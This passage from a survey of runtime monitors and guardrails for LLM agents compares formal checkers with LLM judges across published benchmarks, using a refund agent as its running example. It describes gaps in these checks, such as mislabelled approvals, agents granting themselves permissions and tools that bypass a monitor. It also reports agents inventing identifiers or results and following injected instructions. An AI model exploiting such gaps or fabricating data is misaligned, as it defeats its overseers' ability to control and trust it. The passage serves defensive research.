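| Cooking game | 98–99% for five models, 87% for the smallest |
| Package delivery | 77–79% |

In the delivery environment, the largest models did no better than the smallest, so the errors probably come from the task rather than model size. The prompt asks whether an action satisfies a proposition, but some of the delivery rules depend on which areas of the truck are free. Even with 99% accuracy at each step, the chance of at least one error on a given proposition over 50 independent steps is 39%. TRAC outperforms the judges, but its individual verdicts may still not be dependable enough for a gate.

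### Predicting violations

A further version of TRAC tries to prevent violations. It samples several continuations of the session, up to three steps ahead, and estimates how likely the agent is to break a rule. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, it intervenes in one of three ways:

- It generates five candidate outputs and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It adds the remaining formula to the agent's prompt, in plain English.
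- It takes the next output from a copy of the model whose only instruction is to follow the rules.

In tests with 40 runs per method, every combination of agent model and environment had fewer violations with at least one of these interventions, and task performance did not fall significantly. But choosing the best of three methods after seeing the results makes the benefit look more reliable than it is. A shop would have to choose a method using some sessions and test it on others.

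Prediction is most useful when a gate would act too late. One cooking rule allows the agent to take the knife only if it will cut something within four steps, so whether it may take the knife depends on what it does next. Prediction is less useful for R2, because a gate can stop the refund. The sampled continuations also contain no new outside input, so a prediction for the refund agent would leave out the customer's replies.

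The samples may also miss a violation, so prediction cannot replace the gate. Ferrando (2025) proposes in *Watchdogs and Oracles* that language models suggest likely continuations while formal methods still enforce the rules. If the predictions are unreliable, the system discards them and returns to ordinary monitoring.

### FormalJudge: a model writes the specification

*FormalJudge* gives the language model a larger role. The model breaks the user's instructions into narrow questions about the trace. Code reads the answers from structured fields where it can, and the model answers the rest. The system then combines these answers in a Dafny specification, and the solver Z3 decides whether the trace complies.

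In the paper's example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800. If the trip includes a flight, the hotel booking must start on the day of arrival. The flight arrives on 16 March but the booking starts on 15 March, so the solver reports a violation. However, the formula only requires the booking to start on or after the arrival date, so a booking from 17 March would pass even though it breaks the user's instruction. The solver cannot detect this error because it checks the booking only against the formula.

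For R2, it would be safer for the model to extract the step numbers of the first refund and the first approval and let the solver compare them. If the model instead answered "Did an approval come before the refund?", it would be doing the temporal reasoning itself.

The table shows average accuracy over seven agent models, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. Agent-SafetyBench covers harmful actions, VitaBench covers users' constraints in tasks such as food delivery and travel, and Deceivers covers agents that invent results.

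| Method | Agent-SafetyBench | VitaBench | Deceivers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM judge | 59.9% | 66.2% | 65.4% |
| Judge with structured data | 65.3% | 67.3% | 73.9% |
| Judge that writes Python checks | 66.4% | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| *FormalJudge* | 76.2% | 74.8% | 93.7% |

"Accuracy" here means agreement with a majority vote of three frontier models, each of which assessed every trace three times. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, also acted as the judge. The figures therefore don't measure how often the verdicts would match those of people who know the rules.

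The proof may also add little to the improvement. Each verdict concerns one finished trace with known facts, so a Python program with the same facts and conditions would return the same answer. The paper argues that Dafny can prove a property for every input while Python can check only particular runs, but these verdicts don't need a proof for every input. The gain over the Python judge probably comes mostly from asking narrow questions and reading structured fields directly.

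This decomposition seems to help small models in particular. Using *FormalJudge*, a 7-billion-parameter judge detected deception by 72-billion-parameter agents with more than 90% accuracy. The paper attributes most of the remaining errors to the language model, which sometimes breaks down the instruction incorrectly or extracts a wrong fact.

The specifications can also serve as feedback. When Claude Opus 4.5, acting as the agent, received the Dafny specification and the violated conditions, its safety score rose from 70.7% to 99.8% over three rounds of revision. Feedback from a judge that reasoned step by step raised it to 85.5%. Qwen-7B improved too, but only from 30.8% to 49.4%. An agent that has the specification can tailor its answer to it, so a wrong specification might raise the score without making the agent safer.

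### VeriGuard: a proof about the checker's code

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a Python function that decides whether to allow an action, and a contract that states what must be true before and after the function runs. For R2, the contract could require the function to allow a refund only if its argument `approved` is true.

The model first asks the user about ambiguities. If no user is available, it picks the most plausible interpretation. Generated test cases then check the function, and the program verifier Nagini tries to prove that the function meets the contract. If a test or proof fails, the model uses the result to revise its work. A successful proof covers every possible input to the function.

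However, the proof does not show that the function's arguments are correct. During operation, another language-model component fills them in from the agent's data, which may be unstructured. If the refund agent writes "my supervisor is fine with this" and the component sets `approved` to true, the verified function allows the refund, just as a false `approve` label would in TRAC. The function and the contract also come from the same request, so a misreading of it may affect both, which makes the questions to the user an important safeguard.

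When the function detects a violation, Miculicich and colleagues' system can end the task, block the action, withhold the tool's result, or explain the problem to the agent and request a new plan. Their tests cover access-control rules and attacks on agents. In one test, a hospital agent must refuse questions that need databases closed to the user's role. The tests concern permissions more than the order of events.

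### Separate monitors and an "unsure" verdict

The simplest way for the shop to combine the approaches is to put a gate on R1 and R2, check R3 when the session ends, and send refusals to a judge for R4. The judge can block a message or ask for a human review, but it cannot permit a tool call that the gate has refused, so its mistakes cannot cause a violation of R1 or R2.

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar design with three monitors, which check locations, the order and timing of events, and the content of text. In the main scenario, an agent plans a medical evacuation. It requests a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line and amends the cargo manifest. The cargo field looks harmless, but the free text mentions ammunition. Each call is acceptable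 by itself, but a marked aircraft may not cross the line with ammunition on board, so the system must refuse the crossing.

A monitor can return "satisfied", "violated", "presumably satisfied" or "presumably violated". "Presumably" means that a heuristic produced the verdict. The system uses the most serious verdict from any monitor, and its operator chooses whether to block presumed violations or refer them to a person.

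"Presumably" expresses doubt about how to interpret an event, which is different from a verdict that is still open because it depends on a later event. None of the rules in this system requires a later event, so its verdicts never stay open. R3, which requires a confirmation after a refund, would need both kinds of uncertainty. The customer may still be waiting for the confirmation, and it may also be unclear whether "That's all sorted for you" counts as one.

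The researchers tested nine attacks and nine harmless sessions in the evacuation scenario:

| Checker | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless sessions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one monitor | 78% | 0% |
| Best pair (locations and text) | 33% | 0% |
| All three, blocking definite violations | 11% | 0% |
| All three, also blocking presumed violations | 0% | 0% |
| Rules about single calls | 67% | 33% |

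The researchers designed these attacks against their own rules, which largely explains why all three monitors were needed. With only nine attacks, the true rate of missed attacks could still be as high as 30%. A further 400 randomised sessions lowered that upper limit to 1.8%, but they used variations on the same kinds of attack. The text monitor was a keyword list standing in for a learned model, so these results don't show how well a learned model would perform.

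The randomised sessions also showed that a formal rule can be implemented incorrectly. They exposed a bug in the checker that the hand-written tests had missed. The checker looked up release permissions in two inconsistent ways and refused all 33 harmless sessions that opened a legitimate data channel.

In another test, a scripted planner that did not know the release rules tried to deliver medical records in 400 simulated missions. Without the monitors, it delivered the record in every mission but broke a rule in 77.0% of them. With the monitors, it broke no rules and delivered the record in 85.0% of missions. In the 60 missions it abandoned, no permitted facility was reachable, so any delivery would have broken a rule.

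Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues also found two ways around their checks. Three tools could put a record in a forbidden location without going through the location monitor, and the agent could grant itself the permission it needed. They extended the location check to every tool that places records, and permissions must now come from someone other than the agent. The shop needs the same restriction on who gives approval under R2, or the agent could approve its own refunds.

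*ShieldAgent* (2025) combines exact and probabilistic checks within each decision. It extracts propositions from the agent's output, retrieves the relevant "rule circuits" (sets of rules linked to an action) and generates code to check each rule. It then decides by probabilistic inference. This is reasonable for weighing doubtful evidence about a vague rule such as R4. For R2, though, the shop would want a definite violation to block the refund whatever the overall probability.

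### What the trace has to record

All these designs depend on what the log contains. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues replayed traces of recorded agent runs through MonPoly, an existing monitor for metric first-order temporal logic. They wrote five general rules, each requiring prior approval for one kind of risky action: deleting something, disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or setting.

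STAC contains attacks made up of calls that each look harmless alone. AgentDojo tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads. All AgentDojo runs below used GPT-4o.

| Recorded runs | Runs flagged |
| --- | --- |
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

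The traces lacked the relevant history. None of the AgentDojo runs recorded an explicit approval, and only six STAC chains did. Without approvals, "no transfer before an approval" becomes "no transfer", and a list of risky tool names would give the same verdicts. The traces also had no timestamps, which ruled out testing rules with deadlines. The temporal reasoning was evidently not the problem, since a monitor with a machine-checked proof of correctness and another that uses a different algorithm flagged the same 347 STAC chains.

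With these error rates, the rules could help select sessions for human review, but they would be poorly suited to blocking sessions automatically. If 100 of 10,000 sessions were successful attacks, the monitor would flag about 70 of them along with 2,900 harmless sessions.

The rules worked better when they could use earlier data. For AgentDojo's banking tasks, the researchers changed the rule about money to flag only transfers to payees who had not appeared in the account records. The share of harmless runs flagged fell from 44.0% to 24.0%, while detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The banking tasks had only 25 harmless runs, but larger samples from other models also showed fewer false alarms.

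Labelling errors affected this study too, even though it used no language model. The labelling function searched tool names for keywords, and the keyword "ack", meant to find acknowledgements, also matched unrelated Slack tools. The function also labelled some read-only calls as approvals or financial actions. Correcting these errors raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the share of harmless runs flagged from 31.7% to 29.3%. On a separate set of 54 hand-labelled tool names, the keyword method had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.84.

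Better logs would not help detect violations that depend on the meaning of text. On R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe, the five rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involved problems such as misinformation or privacy leaks, which would require a learned checker to detect.

For the structural rules, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event. Here is how the shop could use them:

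| Fields | Use for the refund agent |
| --- | --- |
| `timestamp`, `session_id` | check deadlines such as R6 and keep sessions apart |
| `actor`, `source`, `trust_domain` | identify who approved a refund and where the information came from |
| `tool`, `action` | recognise a refund or an approval |
| `object`, `recipient` | match an approval to an order, as R5 requires, and check who receives the money |
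| `approval_id` | link each refund to its approval |
| `state_before`, `state_after` | check whether the refund actually took effect |

The program that runs the tools already has this information when the agent makes a call, so recording it takes little extra work. Trace content can be tampered with, so the shop also needs to protect the log and check where its entries come from.

Adding more fields won't by itself supply the missing approvals. Each AgentDojo run has only one user message, at the start, so the user cannot approve anything the agent proposes. In τ-bench, where users and agents converse, the user gives explicit permission before the agent changes any data in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded sessions. But users do this in ordinary messages, and none of τ-bench's 26 tools records it. A monitor would need a language model to label those messages, or the benchmark would need an approval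 tool that the user operates.

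## Comparing checkers on the same tasks

Most papers test one kind of guard, using their own rules and labels. Agent-C's perfect conformance and TRAC's lead over LLM judges, for example, were both measured against the formal rules themselves. To choose between a monitor and a judge, the shop needs to test both on the same traces, using correct answers that neither one produced.

### A fair test for the refund agent

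1. Agree on one reading of each rule with the policy's owner, such as whether an approval covers one refund or the whole session, and use it for both checkers.
2. Give both checkers the same evidence. If the monitor can look up who owns an order, the judge should receive that fact too.
3. Collect traces that nobody used to develop either checker, including pairs that differ only in the order of two calls. Two people label each trace against each rule without seeing any verdict, then settle their disagreements.
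4. Run both checkers on these traces and count missed violations and false alarms separately for each rule.
5. Run the live agent on the same tasks with no gate, with the monitor as a gate and with the judge as a gate. Compare the safe success rates.
6. Record how long each check takes and how long each task takes in total.
7. Record the hours people spend on formulas, prompts, labels and corrections, and give both sides the same budget.

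R1 to R3 allow a direct comparison of the checkers. R4 needs a separate comparison, because a combined score would mostly reflect how many rules concern free text.

Both checkers see the same traces in step 4, so only the traces on which they differ show which is better. Suppose that out of 300 violations, the judge misses 12 and the monitor misses 6, with 4 missed by both. Then the judge alone misses 8 and the monitor alone misses 2. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 11% of the time, so the monitor's having half as many misses would be only weak evidence that it is better.

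*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) illustrates steps 3 and 4 with 2,160 sessions from the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Two people independently labelled 120 sessions for task correctness, policy compliance and whether the agent was right to change the database. An LLM judge repeated its own verdict in 98.2% of sessions but agreed with the benchmark's final-state score in only 56.2%, so a consistent judge can still measure something different from the benchmark.

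The agent changed the database against the policy in 11 sessions confirmed by the labels. The judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on what its prompt included, and a stronger judge passed 6. With the policy document in its prompt, the stronger judge caught all 11, but it also rejected most of the correct sessions.

A simple rule-based check also caught all 11. It compares whether the task called for a change with whether the agent made one, but whether a change was called for comes from the benchmark's answer key, which a working shop doesn't have. With only 11 cases, a checker that catches every one could still have a miss rate of up to 24%, by the same 95% bound as before.

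Im's experiment also shows why step 2 matters. Three gates did not significantly reduce forbidden changes, which occurred in 11.1% of sessions without gates. In the sessions Im traced, the gates rejected valid requests because the summary given to them left out the order's status and the customer's authentication.

### How a gate changes the safe success rate

A gate can raise or lower the safe success rate. Suppose that without a gate, the agent completes a share s of its tasks safely, and that on a further share b it commits a violation that the gate would block. Let f be the share of the safe completions that false alarms spoil, and r the share of the blocked tasks that the agent goes on to complete safely. With the gate, the safe success rate is

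s(1 − f) + br

The gate therefore helps if br is greater than sf. With invented values of s = 60%, b = 20%, f = 5% and r = 50%, the rate rises from 60% to 67%. If f and r are both 10%, it instead falls from 60% to 56%, even though the gate blocks the same violations.

Recorded traces can show how often a gate would have raised an alarm, but step 5 needs a live agent to measure r, because the recorded agent never had to respond to a block.

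Dantas and colleagues suggest setting a maximum delay and a minimum share of the policy that the specification language must express, then choosing the system with the highest safe success rate that meets both limits. None of the 38 studies in their review reports all three measures consistently on the same tasks.

### ContrAgent on SOPBench

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent, their system of LTLf contracts, on four benchmarks and compared it with learned alternatives on three of them, an unusually broad evaluation for this field. Only the first benchmark, SOPBench, involved a live agent. SOPBench covers seven areas of customer service, such as banking and healthcare. Each task comes with a procedure and a label indicating whether the procedure permits the customer's request.

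The experiment used 40 tasks in each area, with gemini-2.5-flash as the agent. "Success" is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks that ended with the action blocked.

| Setting | Success | Safety | Median extra time per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No guard | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
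| LLM judge checks every call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The judge was as safe as ContrAgent but stopped most of the legitimate requests as well, so the two scores only make sense together.

The gap widened as procedures got longer. On tasks with one or two constraints, an agent with the procedure in its prompt completed 87% of permitted tasks and an agent behind the judge completed 68%. With ten or more constraints, these figures fell to 18% and 6%. ContrAgent's success stayed at 77% or higher and its safety at 92% or higher. But for the shortest procedures, prompting was as safe as ContrAgent and completed more tasks, 87% against 78%. A shop with only a few simple rules may therefore gain little from contracts, at least if its agent follows instructions well.

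With a weaker agent, gemini-2.5-flash-lite, the safety of prompting fell from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. ContrAgent's success fell from 90% to 68%, since a gate can't make a weak agent better at the task.

The test gives contracts an important advantage, because SOPBench supplies each procedure as a structured set of constraints and Xiao and colleagues compiled their contracts from that structure. They therefore avoided most of the work of deciding what an English policy means. The labels presumably come from the same constraints, so the test provides little evidence about whether somebody could have written the contracts correctly from prose.

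The contracts also did worse on recorded traces. Xiao and colleagues tested them on SOPBench runs from 23 agent models. False alarms stayed below 1% for 19 of the models, but the contracts caught only 75.1% of 5,435 unsafe traces. For gemini-2.5-flash, the agent in the live test, they caught 54.7% of 95 unsafe traces. Labelling errors explain almost none of the misses, since supplying the true value of the most influential proposition raised the overall catch rate only to 75.4%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the contracts do not cover every violation.

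The monitor applied its rules exactly, but those rules missed a quarter of the unsafe traces. It is not obvious how this fits with 98% safety in the live test. One possible explanation is that the live agent, which did not have the procedure in its prompt, made cruder mistakes than the recorded agents.

### ContrAgent on recorded runs

Xiao and colleagues replayed runs from 22 agent models on AgentDojo, the benchmark of hidden instructions in tool results. Their contracts treat a value as untrusted if it first appears in a tool's output and the user never mentioned it. They reject any call that sends money or data to an untrusted target, unless the task legitimately needs that target. The contracts cut the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%, with false alarms on 0.8% of harmless runs.

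The MFOTL replay raised far more false alarms than ContrAgent on harmless AgentDojo runs, probably because of its rules rather than the logic they are written in. ContrAgent's contracts take the legitimate targets from each task's reference solution and the benchmark's default data. A live gate would have to get them from somewhere else.

One group of runs used GPT-4o as the agent and can be compared with learned defences. Xiao and colleagues took the figures for the other defences from published results.

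| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Added delay per call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.7% | 72.6% | none |
| ContrAgent, without learning from attacks | 11.1% | 71.8% | 0.16 ms |
| Trained classifier | 7.95% | 41.9% | about 50 ms |
| Language model that removes unneeded tools | 6.84% | 71.8% | about 500 ms |
| ContrAgent, with rules learned from the attacks | 0.79% | 72.6% | 0.16 ms |

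The last row isn't a fair test because, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, they extracted its rules from the same attacks they used for scoring. Among the other rows, the language model that removes tools stopped more attacks than ContrAgent and completed the same share of harmless tasks, but it was about 3,000 times slower. Across the 22 models, 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed involved no malicious tool call. Some only changed the agent's written reply.

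On R-Judge's labelled agent records, ContrAgent had an F1 score of 91.8%, with 97.0% precision and 87.0% recall, which means it missed about 39 of the 301 unsafe records and raised about 8 false alarms on the 270 safe ones. GPT-4o as a judge scored 74.4%, and the benchmark's human baseline is about 89%. AgentAuditor, a judge based on Gemini 2 that retrieves similar past cases before deciding, did better than ContrAgent. The records ContrAgent missed depended on the meaning of text, so a learned judge has an advantage on them.

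The general rules in the MFOTL replay caught far fewer of these unsafe records. The results of two formal monitors can therefore differ more from each other than from a judge's, depending on who wrote the rules and for what purpose. Xiao and colleagues based their rules on R-Judge's list of risk types, so those rules may suit these records better than new ones.

The fourth benchmark, τ²-bench, has policies written in ordinary English. Xiao and colleagues found 37 rules that a program can check using tool names, arguments and call order, and left out rules that need facts from the database. They then checked 4,464 recorded sessions. In the table, the first number in each cell is the share of tasks with the right outcome in all four attempts. The second is the share of tasks that met this condition and in which no attempt broke any of the 37 rules.

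| Agent model | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 | 59.6% → 0% | 36.0% → 0% | 25.4% → 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% → 46.5% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 19.3% → 12.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 38.6% → 13.2% | 26.0% → 14.0% | 17.5% → 2.6% |
| o4-mini | 45.6% → 41.2% | 38.0% → 30.0% | 26.3% → 12.3% |

Claude's zeros come mostly from one minor rule, which forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude broke it in 97–99% of its successful sessions. Without that rule, its second numbers rise to 59%, 26% and 19%. The telecom result for o4-mini is more worrying, because in 46% of its successful sessions it often acted before looking up the customer's data usage. This part of the study had no independent labels or competing judge, so it measures how often agents broke the encoded rules, not how accurate ContrAgent was.

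Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, whose software for enforcing contracts on agents was the starting point for ContrAgent. All the agent models in the main comparisons date from 2025 or earlier. Xiao and colleagues report the delay of each check but not the hours people spent inspecting the contracts, so the study can't show which approach takes less work to set up.

### The verifier tax

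Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) report a much less encouraging result in *The Verifier Tax*. They tested two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. In the guarded setting, the same model planned each step, proposed an action and then checked that action against the policy in its prompt. If it rejected an action, the agent received a critique and tried again. After three rejections in one turn, the last proposal went through anyway.

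The abstract says that checking intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions but that safe success stayed below 5% in most settings. The 94% figure applies only to GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks. The results for each model, averaged over three runs, were:

| Model and tasks | Correct outcome, unguarded | Correct outcome, guarded | Safe success, unguarded | Safe success, guarded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
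| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Safe success was close to zero without checking in all of these settings. Checking did not lower it in any of them, but it stayed close to zero. The checked agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens per task, partly because they had a separate planning step that the unguarded agent didn't have.

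The main violation was inventing an identifier. In one retail session, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted these details, and the agent completed the task. A model that reads the proposed call may not detect that the agent made up the name. Sah and colleagues recommend a programmed check that rejects any identifier that did not appear earlier in the session. This is a simple temporal rule that a monitor could check by comparing strings.

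The invented identifiers also make the 94% figure hard to interpret. A separate audit script still found a violation in about 97% of the guarded retail sessions in which GPT-OSS-20B reached the right outcome. The interception rate therefore probably omits many of the violations the audit counted.

Sah and colleagues attribute the low safe success rate mainly to agents' inability to recover from a rejection, but their figures only partly support this. Sessions with a rejection but no tool error reached the right outcome 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for sessions with neither. Agents usually failed even without a rejection or a tool error. Only 28 sessions reached the limit of three rejections, so allowing more attempts would have changed little.

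### Why Agent-C's results look so different

Kamath and colleagues used the same airline and retail tasks, and safe success rose for every agent model they tested. With Qwen3-8B on the retail tasks, for example, it went from 11.3% without a guard to 42.1% with Agent-C. The two studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Verifier tax study | Agent-C study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checker | the agent's own language model with the policy in its prompt | a logic solver with encoded rules |
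| After repeated rejections | the last proposal runs | no rejected call runs |
| Agent models | GPT-OSS-20B, GLM-4-9B | three Qwen3 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 |
| Simulated customer | Qwen2.5-7B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Definition of a violation | a separate audit, which includes invented identifiers | the rules that Agent-C enforces |
| Safe success without a guard | 0–2.6% | 11.3–76.5% |

Different definitions of a violation probably explain much of the gap. Agent-C's safe success might be lower under a strict audit for invented identifiers. Its rules would still block some of them, because the customer the agent looked up has to match the owner of the order, but they would allow a guess that happened to be correct.

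The type of checker matters too. The Agent-C study gives a more controlled comparison because the agent, tasks and customer stay the same. With Qwen3-32B on the retail tasks, the learned guard DynaGuard cut safe success by more than half, while Agent-C more than doubled it. DynaGuard probably had a high f, a low r or both in the formula above. When Agent-C rejects a call, it immediately gives the agent another chance to produce an acceptable one, which should raise r.

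A gate can also help just by preventing a mistake. In *τ-bench*-style scoring, a forbidden cancellation leaves the database in the wrong state, and the agent may have no way to undo it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a case in which fixed rules raised both safety and task success for this reason. Blocking is most useful when the forbidden action would also have ruined the task, and less useful when the agent was taking a shortcut to the right result, as with "John Doe".

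### Tests with newer models

Studies from October and November 2026 use newer agents, but each tests its own guard. They can therefore confirm the general pattern, but not ContrAgent's or Agent-C's figures.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) tests a guardrail with machine-checked proofs on τ²-bench and finds that it does not always raise task success. When the agent received feedback after a block, average success across several models fell by 7.9 percentage points in retail but rose by 2.4 points in airline and 2.5 in telecom. With Qwen3.5-4B on the benchmark's official test tasks, success fell from 86.5% to 82.2% overall and by 11.9 points in retail. These figures include successes that broke a rule, so part of the drop could come from the guardrail blocking them.

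*AgentPolicyForge* tests whether a newer agent still needs an external guard. Claude Sonnet 5 carried out forbidden calls in more than 98% of threat scenarios when it was not given the policy. With the policy in its prompt, the rate fell to 14.77% in familiar domains and 13.16% in new ones. A guard trained for the purpose reduced it further, to 8.22% and 7.89%. PolicyGuard-4B, the small classifier from 2025, let through 32.52% and 28.29% of the attacks in the same benchmark. A good agent with the policy in its prompt can therefore be safer than a weak guard, though neither comes close to guaranteeing compliance.

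*Jev-Guard* (2026) comes closest to step 5 of the procedure. It compares a guard based on editable policy trees with an LLM judge, using the same agent, policy, tasks, attacks and explicit rules about scope. Neither guard allowed a covered violation. The agent completed 51 of 64 normal tasks with Jev-Guard and 57 with the judge. Average review time per task was 1.33 seconds for Jev-Guard and 4.80 seconds for the judge. On the normal tasks, Jev-Guard refused 25 actions and the judge refused 3. Nobody labelled the individual actions, so some of those refusals may have been correct.

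### Delay

The widest comparison of delay uses simulated household robots. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attached six guardrails to the same GPT-4o-based agent. They measured each guardrail's own processing time on up to 300 safe tasks and how well it protected against five kinds of attack.

| Guardrail | How it decides | Own delay per task | Attacks that ended in harm |
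| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | | 47.74% |
| AgentSpec | fixed rules | 0.00 s | 35.55% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, EMBGuard | one call to a trained model per check | 0.12–0.60 s | 19.62–34.11% |
| RoboGuard | temporal-logic rules that a language model adapts to each scene | 7.59 s | 23.85% |
| MADRA | debate between language models | 9.72 s | 13.41% |
| RoboSafe | conditions on each action, with a language model reasoning about them | 22.81 s | 5.75% |

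A checker's delay depends mainly on how much work a language model does while the agent is running. RoboGuard uses temporal logic, but it is slower than the trained classifiers because a language model prepares the rules for every scene. A monitor for R2 would have a delay similar to AgentSpec's because R2's formula never changes during a session. ContrAgent's checks took a median of about 0.6 milliseconds per call on τ²-bench, with 43 contracts loaded.

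AgentSpec wrongly stopped only 3.36% of safe tasks, but its rules had little effect on the attacks. RoboSafe protected best but stopped 91.00% of safe tasks, so the agent completed only 11.33% of them, compared with 64.77% without a guardrail.

Total running time can be misleading because a blocked task ends early. This made one version of EMBGuard appear to speed up the agent, with tasks taking 0.96 times as long as without a guardrail. The shop should therefore report a checker's own delay and compare total times only on tasks that finish in every setting. *Jev-Guard* makes this comparison on 48 normal tasks, which took an average of 7.60 seconds with its guard and 10.60 seconds with the judge.

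### How a systematic review grades the evidence

Dantas and colleagues graded nine main claims from the 38 studies in their review using GRADE, a scheme from medicine that rates how close a reported figure is likely to be to the true one. Seven claims received the lowest rating, "very low", two received "moderate", and none received "high".

Each claim started at "high" and lost one level for each of these problems it had: weaknesses in the studies, conflicting results, a test setting far from real use, and too little data. The verifier tax lost three levels, ending at "very low", because it comes from one study on one benchmark. The claim that temporal rules achieve 100% conformance at run time, which two studies support, also ended at "very low". GRADE normally starts observational studies at "low", and Dantas and colleagues note that readers who prefer this stricter approach should lower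 every rating by one level.

The two claims rated "moderate" are that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark, and that language models write syntactically valid LTL more than 90% of the time. Neither claim compares a formal checker with a learned one. A "very low" rating means that better studies would probably produce quite different numbers, not that the claim is false.

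Two details of the review need correcting. It describes the verifier tax as enforcement lowering safe success, but in Sah and colleagues' results no guarded setting had lower safe success than its unguarded baseline. It also lists Agent-C's delay as unmeasured, but Kamath and colleagues report average times per task with and without Agent-C.

The review's coverage is also limited. One person screened the results of the original May 2026 search. When three of the authors repeated the search in September, they agreed on 11 eligible studies that were missing from the 38. Ten of those 11 predated the original search. ContrAgent is not among the 38 either, so the ratings do not account for its four benchmarks.
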